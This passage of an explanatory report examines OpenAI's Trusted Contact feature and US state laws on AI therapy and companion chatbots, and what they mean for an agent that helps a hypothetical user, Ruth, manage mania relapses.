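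ChatGPT can also contact someone the user trusts. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, who has to accept within a week. If automated monitoring detects that the user may be discussing self-harm in a seriously worrying way, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

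Trained staff then review the situation, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they are also concerned, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in with the user. The message includes no transcript. The user can change or remove the contact at any time.

This is a good model for contacting Ruth's sister. It gets consent from both of them, uses human review as a second test and reveals very little. But OpenAI doesn't say how many notifications are justified. The feature also responds only to possible self-harm, so Ruth could spend her savings and sleep three hours a night for a fortnight without her sister receiving a message.

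### Which laws apply?

US states have passed most of the laws aimed specifically at these products. By 25 October 2026, six states had laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots, and 11 states had a total of 12 laws on companion chatbots, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide from an app maker. There was no federal law of this kind.

The therapy laws could affect how a developer describes an agent and whether a clinic can use it. According to Moen, Illinois allows therapy through AI only if a licensed professional conducts it, and it bars clinicians from letting AI "detect emotions or mental states". An Illinois therapist who relied on an agent to judge whether a patient was becoming manic might break that ban. Nevada prohibits AI systems specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person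 provided it. A developer would need legal advice on whether checking a relapse plan counts as such care.

Utah permits mental health chatbots but bans companies from selling users' health information or using what users type to target advertising. The ban matters particularly for an agent that stores a relapse signature, because few documents would reveal more about when someone is likely to spend recklessly. Utah also requires the chatbot to disclose that it is AI before use, when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks.

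The companion laws focus on crises. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires an AI companion to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. A separate section, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), requires a notice that the user is not talking to a human, given at the start and at least every three hours. An agent could follow both rules and still keep reducing its support throughout Ruth's mania.

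California also requires companion chatbots to respond to suicidal thoughts and to measure them with evidence-based methods, according to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*. Governor Newsom signed a stricter law to protect children on 10 September 2026. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). An adult like Ruth might therefore have to prove her age before the agent could support her fully.

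Gluck (2026) reports in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that two other states, Oregon and Washington, have extended their chatbot rules to design and to features that increase engagement. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

New York has gone further for people under 18. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) describes a law that the governor signed on 28 October 2026, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers most chatbots that hold a continuing conversation, including many that companies don't market as companions. A chatbot may not raise a minor's emotions more than it needs to in order to answer them directly. It also may not use information about their health or personal life from an earlier session or from more than 12 hours before. Each violation could cost a company up to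 $25,000.

These rules could prevent a chatbot from using its memory to manipulate a lonely teenager, but they would also rule out much of what a relapse plan requires. An agent couldn't remember a 16-year-old's warning signs from last week or ask unprompted whether those signs had returned. The exceptions that Legal 500 lists, such as customer service and technical assistance, don't include healthcare. Some of the law's terms are also unclear. In *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), Gluck told the Associated Press that it is hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

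The teenager could probably still paste their list into a new conversation each week and ask the agent to review it. But they would have to remember to do this themselves, and they might be least likely to just as they were becoming ill.
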